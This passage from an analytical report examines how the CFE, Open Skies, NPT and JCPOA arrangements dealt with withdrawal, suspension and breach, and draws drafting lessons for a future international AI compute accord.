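The timing also weakens the argument. The American official who rejected Russia's reasons said that its withdrawal would "change nothing on the ground", because Russia had not been carrying out its treaty obligations since 2007. If so, the withdrawal changed Russia's legal position much more than the military balance. The war had changed the balance, but by November 2023 it had already lasted 20 months.

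Germany's note also resembles Russia's earlier reasoning. It cites extraordinary events that had harmed Germany's supreme interests, and it sets a period of 150 days before suspension. Both elements come from the withdrawal clause, which Russia had used to justify suspension in 2007. Germany had a better case because it also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, but its wording suggests that when governments need to suspend a treaty themselves, they find it more attractive to argue that the right to withdraw includes the right to suspend.

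They also gave different amounts of notice. Canada, Belgium and Portugal waited the three months that Article 65 normally requires. The United States and the Netherlands cited urgency and allowed a month. Bulgaria claimed special urgency and suspended the treaty the day after the date of its note. In June 2024 Poland notified the depositary of a suspension that had begun twelve days earlier.

No court has examined any of this, and the depositary lists no objection from another party to the NATO states' suspensions. Russia had the most reason to object, but it had given up its standing to do so under the treaty by leaving. The case therefore shows that states can use Article 62 to get out of their obligations when the remaining parties broadly agree, even if the legal argument is doubtful. A government that wanted to keep the treaty going could have objected, and the dispute would then have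 entered the slow procedure of negotiation and conciliation.

### What remains of the CFE Treaty

Only Belarus based its suspensions on Article 60. In March 2023 Poland stopped exchanging information with Belarus, Russia's ally, and stopped inspections under the treaty. In October Belarus announced that it had suspended the treaty in relation to Poland and the Czech Republic but would continue to perform it towards the other parties. Poland objected. The following June, Belarus suspended the whole treaty, again citing Article 60.

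Acting alone, Belarus could do this only under paragraph 2(c), the rule for interdependent obligations. Its published note doesn't cite that paragraph or identify a breach, so the case is a poor precedent for drafters who hope to rely on 2(c). Nearly all the NATO parties had already suspended the treaty by then, and nobody had much reason to dispute Belarus's action.

Georgia, Moldova and, in December 2025, Kazakhstan also suspended the treaty. As of August 2026, the depositary still listed 29 parties, and all except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine had announced suspensions. The treaty still exists, but at most those three states owe one another full performance.

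Some of what the treaty did could continue without it. The British government said in a statement that it would work with like-minded countries on voluntary stabilising measures (Parallel Parliament, 2023). But the governments had suspended the data exchange and inspections along with the limits, so they would have to agree on new arrangements for openness even among themselves.

### How Open Skies works

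The Open Skies treaty lets each party fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over the whole territory of the others. It does not limit weapons. Its text appears in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992).

Each state has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. The active quota can't exceed the passive one. The rights are equal within each pair of states, so if France may make three flights over another country, that country may make three over France. A state's flights over any one country can't exceed half its own active quota or half that country's passive quota, whichever is less, rounded up. A state with an active quota of nine could make at most five flights over one country, and only three if that country's passive quota were six.

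The treaty allows only sensors that all parties can buy, and it limits how much detail the sensors may record. Any party can ask for copies of the data from any flight, including flights it took no part in. This is most useful to small states, which may have no reconnaissance satellites.

Article XV of the Open Skies Treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice without giving a reason. The two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, must convene a conference of the parties 30 to 60 days after the notice to consider how the withdrawal affects the treaty. The conference gives the remaining parties a chance to decide together what to do while the departing state is still bound, but it has no power to delay the withdrawal or release the other parties from their obligations.

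The Open Skies Treaty could not enter into force until the states with the larger quotas had ratified it. It entered into force on 1 January 2002, 60 days after Russia and Belarus ratified it, which is the waiting period the treaty sets once enough states have joined. But the treaty did not require the states with the larger quotas to remain members for it to stay in force, so the entry requirement had no effect when two of the largest parties left.

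### Two departures from Open Skies

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and left on 22 November (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Treaty on Open Skies*, 2017, since updated). It mainly objected to Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia.

If those violations were material, the United States could have tried to suspend flights with Russia alone, much as it had suspended data and inspections under the CFE Treaty in 2011. It would have had to defend its claim of a breach. According to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question*, the parties have no court-like system for settling disputes, and their consultative commission decides unanimously. By withdrawing, the United States avoided having to prove a breach, but it also gave up its flights over every other party,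 and its allies lost an active member of the treaty over Russia's alleged violations.

Russia then asked the remaining parties for assurances that data from flights over its territory would not reach the United States. In January 2021 it announced that it would leave too. According to an online reference article, *Treaty on Open Skies*, it cited the American withdrawal and the other members' inability to guarantee that they would not share the data. Russia left on 18 December 2021.

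None of the other 32 parties followed. The depositary's list in Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* still included all of them in November 2025, and this appears not to have changed in 2026.

### Data that reach a state that has left

Whatever its other motives for leaving, Russia had a reasonable concern that the United States would still get Open Skies data through its allies. After November 2020 the United States had no right to request copies of the data, but the remaining parties did, and most of them were its NATO allies. If they passed on photographs of Russia, the United States would keep much of the benefit of membership, while Russia could no longer fly over American territory.

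The Open Skies Treaty requires parties to use the data only for the treaty's purposes. Giving the data to a former member would arguably break that rule, so promising not to do it would have added little to the remaining parties' obligations. But Russia had no way to check such a promise, because photographs are easy to copy and allies routinely exchange intelligence.

A similar problem arises when a government withholds data from one party but still gives it to that party's allies. After 2011, Russia no longer received CFE data from the NATO states that had stopped meeting their treaty obligations to it, but its ally Belarus still had a right to that data. The CFE Treaty left it to the Joint Consultative Group, where Russia had a veto, to work out measures to ensure that parties used the data only for the treaty's purposes.

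Drafters of an AI accord could expressly forbid parties to share inspection data with a state that has left the accord or lost access to the data. The rule would then be clear, but still hard to enforce. Drafters could do more by limiting what the data reveal, for example by having inspectors of AI data centres report only whether a site complies. Whatever the accord says, a departing state will keep what it learned while it was a party.

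### Why the flights outlasted the limits

Most parties to the CFE Treaty had accepted its limits mainly in return for Russian restraint. Once Russia was no longer bound, the allies got little in return for keeping the limits. The limits also restricted NATO's planning, deployments and exercises, as Sullivan said in remarks reported in PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*. Open Skies flights each involve a pair of states, so after Russia left, Germany and Belarus could still fly over each other under the same rules. Hosting a few flights a year is also a much smaller burden than giving up weapons in wartime.

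The NATO parties kept to the CFE limits for almost 16 years after Russia stopped implementing the treaty, probably because few of them wanted more heavy weapons until the war in Ukraine. They found the limits hard to accept when Russia was not taking part and they also had an urgent use for the weapons they had given up. Governments under a compute cap would probably have an urgent use for more compute from the start.

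Open Skies' stable membership does not show that the treaty is worth much today. Of its 32 parties, 28 belong to NATO and have other ways of learning about one another's forces. Staying in the treaty requires little of its members, and the depositary's list shows only which states remain, not how often they conduct observation flights.

Still, observation is easier to keep going than limits after a major party leaves, so an AI accord could put its inspections and its compute cap in separate parts. A government could then suspend the cap while still admitting inspectors from the other remaining parties. These parties would know how far each of them had exceeded the old limit, which would make it easier to agree on a new one.

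## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT). No other party left or suspended the treaty in response, and the others remained bound by it. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, they acted against it through the United Nations Security Council, which can impose duties on any UN member.

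The NPT, in force since 1970, divides its parties into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, it may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and trade in what it needs to do so. The UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* counts 191 parties, including North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

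### Article X.1

Article X.1 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must notify all the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and describe those events in its notice. The CFE Treaty later used almost the same formula with a longer notice period.

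As under the CFE Treaty, the departing state decides for itself whether its reasons justify leaving. Article X gives the Security Council no power to stop an exit, but the UN Charter lets the Council impose sanctions on a state that threatens international peace. The three-month notice period gives the Council time to prepare a response and other states time to talk the departing state out of leaving.

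### A notice with one day left

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit IAEA inspectors until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing this demand and joint American and South Korean military exercises. The Security Council called on it to reconsider. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

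In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea then expelled the international inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the treaty was taking effect immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

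In 1993 the three-month notice period allowed time for the pressure and talks that kept North Korea in the treaty. But North Korea suspended its notice instead of revoking it, so it could still threaten to leave almost immediately.

### Is North Korea still a party?

Other parties do not recognise the exit as valid under Article X, according to *Into the Final Week*, the Arms Control Association's report from the treaty's 2026 review conference. They have a strong case that it was not valid in January 2003. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice. If a state could serve most of its notice period and save the last day for later, the others might get one day's warning instead of three months. North Korea also gave new reasons in 2003, including threats from an American administration that had not been in office in 1993, and new reasons seem to call for a new notice.

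It is harder to explain why the 2003 announcement did not at least start a new three-month notice period, which would have ended that April. North Korea never said it was giving new notice, but it clearly meant to leave. The other parties have mostly avoided the question. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate so delegates would not have to decide whether it belonged on the table.

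Whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty affects what the remaining parties may do. If it is, its nuclear tests have been material breaches, and the others could invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. If it left in 2003, it is responsible under the treaty only for what it did before then, chiefly its violations of safeguards.

### Resolution 1718

The Security Council could act whichever answer was right, but it was slow to do so. It received North Korea's announcement in January 2003 and the IAEA board's report of North Korea's non-compliance a month later. It first imposed sanctions in *Resolution 1718 (2006)*, which it adopted five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

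The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows binding measures. It demanded that North Korea conduct no more nuclear tests, "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty (Nautilus Institute, *full text of united nations security council measure 1718*). It also banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and nuclear-related goods, and banned selling it luxury goods.

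The Security Council's demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement can be read in two ways, according to the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*. "Retract" suggests that the withdrawal had not yet taken effect, but the resolution also calls for North Korea to "return" to the treaty, which a state can do only if it has left. The Council made the question less important by also ordering North Korea to act in accordance with the obligations of a party. North Korea therefore owes these duties under the UN Charter even if it no longer owes them under the NPT.

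The other parties could not have achieved this alone, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has lawfully left it. But the resolution did not bring North Korea back into the treaty. North Korea conducted further nuclear tests in 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017, according to *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) by the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European governments. The Council tightened the sanctions after each test, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

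At least one draft AI agreement cites Resolution 1718, but an AI accord could rely on Security Council sanctions only against some states. The resolution passed because none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed it. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so either could block a similar resolution against itself. Timing would also be a problem, because the Council imposed sanctions three years and nine months after North Korea's exit, when the country already had a working device.

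### Why the neighbours stayed

South Korea and Japan had the best grounds for leaving. A hostile neighbour's nuclear bomb is surely an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject, so either country could have given three months' notice under Article X. Governments seldom explain why they stay in a treaty, but these two countries' reasons are easy to infer.

South Korea and Japan both have defence treaties with the United States, which promises to protect them with nuclear weapons if necessary. Nine days after North Korea's 2006 test, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, went to Tokyo to repeat that promise. If either country had built a bomb, it would have risked its alliance with the United States to gain protection the alliance already offered.

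This arrangement is possible because the NPT lets the United States keep the weapons that its allies give up. If a compute cap applied equally to every party, none could use a forbidden system to protect its allies. A state that felt threatened by a defector's AI system would have to rely on its allies' other strengths, such as their conventional or nuclear forces.

The treaty's size also helped it survive North Korea's exit. About 180 other states without nuclear weapons were still bound, and South Korea benefited from their restraint as much as before. If either South Korea or Japan had left, the other would have had a new reason to build a bomb. In the participation model, North Korea was not a critical party. The treaty had also never guaranteed its members neighbours without nuclear weapons, since it allowed five states to keep theirs and three others had never joined.

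South Korea and Japan would also have lost their nuclear trade if they had left. Under Article III, parties may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA can inspect the material. The main suppliers go further and normally require inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities. Both countries have large nuclear power industries and import their uranium, so they need to stay on good terms with these suppliers. The inspections also let each country be fairly confident that the other is not secretly building a bomb. In this respect the NPT works by club reciprocity, because the remaining parties can keep up their own restraint while withholding fuel and technology from a state that leaves.

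Neither country had much to gain from a bomb as long as it trusted the American promise. The NATO states in the CFE Treaty, by contrast, wanted the weapons they had given up.

### The debate in South Korea

South Korean opinion is the best evidence that this restraint may not last. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in February 2022, 71 per cent of South Koreans favoured developing their own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that his country might build them if the threat from North Korea grew worse. The American political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press had argued in 2021 that South Korea could lawfully build them, because North Korea's arsenal was the kind of event that Article X describes.

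The United States responded by strengthening its guarantee. In April 2023 Yoon and President Joe Biden agreed to consult more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. This suggests that South Korea's membership depends heavily on how much it trusts its ally. It also shows that a remaining party can use the possibility of exit to win concessions from its allies. The 71 per cent probably overstates how close the country was to leaving, because survey respondents don't have to weigh the loss of the alliance or of uranium imports as a government would.

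### Proposals to make exit costlier

Since 2003 several groups of governments have proposed that the parties agree on what should follow a withdrawal. The Vienna Group of Ten proposed a typical set of principles, which would preserve the right to withdraw.

One principle is that a state remains liable for violations it committed before it left the treaty. This adds little, since the general law of treaties already preserves that liability.

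The proposal for lasting safeguards would change more, because the IAEA's standard inspection agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state applies only while that state belongs to the NPT. A state can therefore acquire reactors and training as a party, then leave on three months' notice and end the inspections. The group wants all nuclear material, equipment and technology that a state acquired for peaceful purposes under the treaty to stay under IAEA inspection after the state withdraws, or under substitute arrangements if the IAEA can no longer inspect.

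The group also encourages suppliers to write contracts that require a state leaving the treaty to dismantle or return what it bought. Suppliers could do this without waiting for a conference. But North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so no supplier could have demanded the reactor back. Even when there is a supplier, a state leaving to build a bomb is unlikely to return the equipment it needs. A return clause for AI chips would have the same weakness unless the supplier could disable the chips remotely.

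The parties have not adopted these principles, partly because their review conferences, held roughly every five years, decide by consensus. The last conference to adopt a final document was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). That document's action plan contained no measures on withdrawal. Several non-aligned governments have objected that the proposals would rewrite Article X and restrict a sovereign right. They are also reluctant to accept new burdens while the nuclear-weapon states make so little progress on disarmament.

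Later conferences failed over other matters. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them.

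Negotiators at the 2026 conference also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme, apparently because Russia objected. The omission annoyed Japan and South Korea. Even if the conference had adopted a final document, the text would not have criticised the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

Amending the treaty would be even harder. A majority of all parties would have to approve the change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's 35-member board. The amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, so a government that wanted to be able to leave easily could decline to ratify. Drafters of an AI accord would do better to settle the consequences of exit in the original text, before any party knows it wants to leave.

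The Security Council adopted some of these ideas in Resolution 1887 in 2009. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it withdrew, encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to take back what they had supplied, and undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. Iran may become the first state to give such notice since the resolution.

### Iran's threats to leave

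Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. On 28 March, while parliament was not meeting, an Iranian lawmaker announced a fast-tracked bill to leave the NPT, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill's supporters cited Article X. A parliamentary spokesman argued that membership had not protected Iran from nuclear powers or prevented repeated strikes on its facilities, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Attacks on inspected nuclear sites clearly relate to the treaty's subject, so Iran's statement of reasons would be more plausible than North Korea's was.

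The pressure grew in the autumn. On 9 September the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged non-compliance to the Security Council, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) report in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, a dispatch from China's state news agency. Eleven days later, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a new push for withdrawal in parliament. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, called a review of withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity". The National Security Council makes the decision, but the supreme leader has the final word, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The head of that council has said Iran may leave if military action against it resumes, according to *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026), from the Russian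 state outlet Sputnik.

As of 23 November 2026, Iran had not decided to leave the treaty. Its foreign ministry spokesman said that day that Iran was still a party and was keeping its obligations, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports no sign that Iran had sent a formal notice of withdrawal. Most threats to leave international organisations are not carried out, and Iran may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving.

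Iran can also restrict inspections without leaving. It has let the IAEA carry out scheduled inspections at the Bushehr power plant in 2026, but that November Iran, China and Russia said in a joint statement that inspectors could fully return only if attacks and threats ended. The statement appears in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster aligned with Iran. Like Russia under the CFE Treaty after 2007, Iran remains a party while giving the others less information. China and Russia both voted for Resolution 1718, but their support for Iran makes a similar resolution against it much less likely. Russia nevertheless does not want Iran to leave the treaty, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

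If Iran left the treaty and built a bomb, its neighbours would have weaker reasons to stay than South Korea and Japan had. No treaty commits the United States to defend Saudi Arabia with nuclear weapons, and the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a nuclear bomb.

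## The Iran nuclear deal after the United States left

Iran kept to its 2015 nuclear deal for a year after the United States left, then exceeded the deal's limits step by step while international inspectors measured by how much. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which Iran concluded with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes the parties' undertakings as "voluntary measures". It was a political arrangement, not a treaty, so the Vienna Convention's rules on breach and withdrawal don't govern it directly. Treaty drafters can still learn from it because it had several parties, limits that inspectors could measure, and written rules on when a party could stop performing.

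### The bargain

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations, and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years, and to keep its stockpile of enriched uranium under 300 kg. It would not enrich uranium at Fordow, an underground site, during that time. For ten years, it would use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant at Natanz.

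In return, the other side agreed to lift UN, European and American sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. The exchange took effect on 16 January 2016, after IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps required of it, according to a timeline in The Washington Times (2026).

The limits lengthened Iran's breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains that this usually means the time a state needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, it was two to three months in 2013 and one year under the deal. Building a working weapon would take longer, and an American official told the Senate in 2013 that Iran would need as much as a year to do it.

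### The rules for ceasing to perform

In paragraph 26 of the deal, the United States promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted. The paragraph also records Iran's statement that it would treat reimposed or new nuclear-related sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The other parties accepted a text containing this statement, though they did not expressly grant Iran the right to stop. The paragraph does not require Iran to give notice or to keep its response proportionate to the injury.

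Paragraph 36 sets out a process for disputes:

1. A participant that thinks the other side is not meeting its commitments refers the matter to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days, which the participants can extend by consensus.
2. Any participant can then take the matter to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days, again extendable by consensus. Alongside this or instead of it, either side of the dispute can ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
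3. The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied and considers the matter "significant non-performance", it can stop performing its own commitments in whole or in part, notify the UN Security Council, or do both.

The deal's dispute process takes 35 days without extensions, compared with more than two years for conciliation under the Vienna Convention. The complaining party also decides for itself whether the failure to comply is significant, so the accused party can't block the result the way Russia could in the consultative group of the treaty on conventional forces.

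Paragraph 37 of the deal contains the snapback, a procedure for restoring lifted sanctions. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, the Council has 30 days after a participant notifies it to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it doesn't, its earlier sanctions resolutions apply again. The notifying state can stop the process during those 30 days by telling the Council that the parties have settled the matter.

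Normally a permanent member of the Council can protect an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under the snapback, the Council votes instead on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so a single permanent member can bring them back by vetoing it.

Snapback was useless to Iran because if Iran had complained to the Security Council about the United States and the Council had then failed to act, the sanctions would have returned against Iran. In practice, Iran's main remedy was to stop carrying out its own commitments.

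### From compliance to 60 per cent

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose its sanctions. The deal had no withdrawal clause, and the United States did not use the dispute process first. UN and European sanctions stayed lifted, but many European companies stopped trading with Iran to keep their access to the American market. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, set up a company called INSTEX to handle payments without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction.

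Iran kept to the limits for a year. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of them, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. It argued that those parties' efforts had not preserved the benefits of the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*. In July, the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran was over the limits.

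The table uses IAEA figures that the E3 quoted in their letter to the Security Council of 28 August 2025.

| | Limit in the deal | IAEA report, November 2019 | IAEA report, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg | 372.3 kg | 8,413.3 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 4.5% | 60% |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None | Restarted | Up to 60% |
| Heavy water, used in some reactors | 130 tonnes | Just over 130 tonnes | Not known |

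Iran's first steps were small and easy to undo. It could have shipped out or diluted the extra uranium within weeks. It announced each step in advance and, by Russia's account, repeatedly offered to return to the limits if the other side also returned to its commitments. A government that wanted to regain sanctions relief and avoid war might well have behaved this way.

In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal. In April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. Most enrichment work happens in the early stages, so uranium at 60 per cent needs little more to reach 90 per cent. By May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 245 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its rough measure for one bomb, so Iran had enough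 for nine if it enriched the material further.

Breakout time shrank accordingly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), an American official estimated it at as little as one week in March 2022, and American military intelligence estimated it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. These estimates are rough. In March 2023 the head of the American armed forces told Congress it was 10 to 15 days, according to an earlier edition of the report.

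### Why the Europeans waited

The E3 referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. By 4 February the participants had extended the discussion indefinitely, according to a chart by Iran Watch. The process should have ended in 35 days but stayed open for more than five years.

The E3 had good reasons not to trigger snapback. Iran had said that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, so snapback would probably have destroyed what was left of the deal. The E3 also had no milder option, since all the old resolutions would have come back together. And once one of the remaining parties had complained to the Security Council, the United States, which had left the deal but was still a permanent member of the Council, could have ensured the deal's collapse by vetoing any attempt to keep the sanctions lifted.

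In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231 lists it by name among the participants, and that leaving a non-binding deal could not take away a right the resolution gave it. Most Council members disagreed, and the Council did not act on the US notice. Drafters could prevent this argument by stating that a party loses its remedies when it leaves.

The E3 spent 2021 and 2022 trying to bring both Iran and the United States back to the deal. They say in their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) that Iran refused two proposed packages in 2022 and kept making demands that went beyond the deal. The European Union was due to end another set of sanctions in October 2023 but kept them, as did the United Kingdom.

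After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the bombed sites. By then, the E3 had little left to lose by using snapback. Their right to use it was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. In July the E3 offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and addressed concerns about its stockpile. They judged Iran's response inadequate and notified the Council on 28 August.

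The Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the right to restore them was due to expire, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Because the expiry date was fixed, the E3 could have lost that right by giving diplomacy another few months. An AI accord could instead keep such a right in force while a complaint is pending.

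### Was Iran entitled to respond in kind?

Iran's argument is strongest for 2019. The United States had reimposed the sanctions that paragraph 26 covers, and Iran had said in that paragraph what it would do if that happened. It also waited a year before responding. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called its steps "remedial measures" that were incremental, proportionate and within its rights under the deal.

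The Europeans reply that Iran made its commitments to all the other parties. They say they stayed in the deal after the United States left and kept their own promises throughout. On this view, even if Iran had a grievance against the United States, it had no right to give the E3, Russia and China less than it had promised them.

The wording of paragraph 26 favours Iran on this point, because Iran's statement does not distinguish between the party that reimposes sanctions and the rest. The E3 do not address the paragraph in their letter to the Council. Such a distinction would have been hard to draw anyway, since Iran could not enrich uranium to 4.5 per cent with respect to the United States while keeping to the 3.67 per cent limit with respect to France.

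The bargain also depended heavily on the United States. Without American participation, Iran still faced all the limits it had agreed to but lost much of the trade it had accepted them for. In the participation model's terms, the United States was a critical party for Iran but not for the E3, which still gained from Iran's restraint and gave up fairly little to keep it.

Iran's case weakens as its steps get larger. Paragraph 26 let it cease performing "in whole", so 60 per cent enrichment may have been consistent with the wording. But the E3 pointed out that Iran had no credible civilian use for the material, and a stockpile sufficient for nine bombs hardly seems a proportionate response to lost oil sales. If the deal had been a treaty and Iran had relied on the law of countermeasures, its response would have had to be proportionate. Drafters who include a right to stop performing "in whole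 or in part" should decide whether to require proportionality as well.

Paragraph 26 could release Iran only from the deal. Iran also had to accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has threatened to leave but has not left. According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, when Iran passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, the agency's head replied that a state could not suspend those inspections under any circumstances.

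### Was the snapback valid?

Even if Iran was entitled to stop performing, the E3 may have been entitled to restore the sanctions, because the other side had lifted them in exchange for limits that Iran no longer kept. Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant notify the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", whether or not the other party had an excuse.

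Russia and China deny that the E3 ever triggered snapback. The Russian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (2025) gives the fullest statement of their case and makes three main arguments. First, the E3 had to exhaust the dispute process in paragraph 36 before triggering snapback, and they had not. Second, the E3 could not claim rights under the deal because they had broken it themselves, for example by keeping sanctions in October 2023. Third, Iran's conduct was a lawful reaction to the American exit, so it was not significant non-performance.

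The procedural point has some merit, because the participants had extended the first stage by consensus and never formally ended it. Paragraph 36 also doesn't specify whether the 15 days are calendar or working days, or how a complaint passes from one stage to the next. But Russia also argued that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the process, and paragraph 36 lets any participant refer a complaint without such a decision. If the commission had to agree first, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself.

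Russia's argument is also inconsistent. Its letter says that the gaps made it impossible to start the dispute process, but also that Iran had exhausted every recourse under paragraph 36 before it took its first step to reduce its commitments in 2019. The E3 call their own 2020 referral the first ever. Iran has a stronger case under paragraph 26, which doesn't mention exhausting the dispute process.

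The complaint about the E3's own conduct is harder to dismiss. The E3 kept sanctions that they had promised to end, and their best justification is that Iran had already broken the deal. Iran defends its own breaches in much the same way, by saying that the United States broke the deal first. The two cases differ in scale and timing, because by October 2023 Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for two and a half years. If a party lost its remedies whenever it had failed in any way itself, few parties to a long-running dispute would have any.

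On balance, the E3 have the better reading of Resolution 2231, but they haven't persuaded the governments whose help they need. Britain says every UN member must apply the restored sanctions, while Russia and China say the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. In September 2026, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair and its panel of experts had no members (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The draft had 11 votes in favour.

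No veto could stop snapback from restoring sanctions, but a veto could still block the decisions needed to enforce them. If an AI accord copied the procedure, for instance to cut off a defector's supply of chips, its original text would need to appoint and fund the enforcement body.

### What inspectors saw, and what they lost

For the first three years after the American exit, the remaining parties could follow Iran's conduct in detail. The IAEA reported an enriched uranium stockpile of 372.3 kg and an enrichment level of 4.5 per cent, so nobody had to guess whether Iran was rushing for a bomb or applying pressure. The naval powers of 1938, by contrast, had only rumours. Accurate figures allowed the E3 to keep negotiating in 2019 and 2020 without great risk.

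Inspectors could not make the parties agree on a response, and they could report only on what Iran let them see. After February 2021 the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. This gap is hard to close because inspectors who return years later can count the centrifuges Iran shows them but must rely partly on Iran's records to work out whether others exist.

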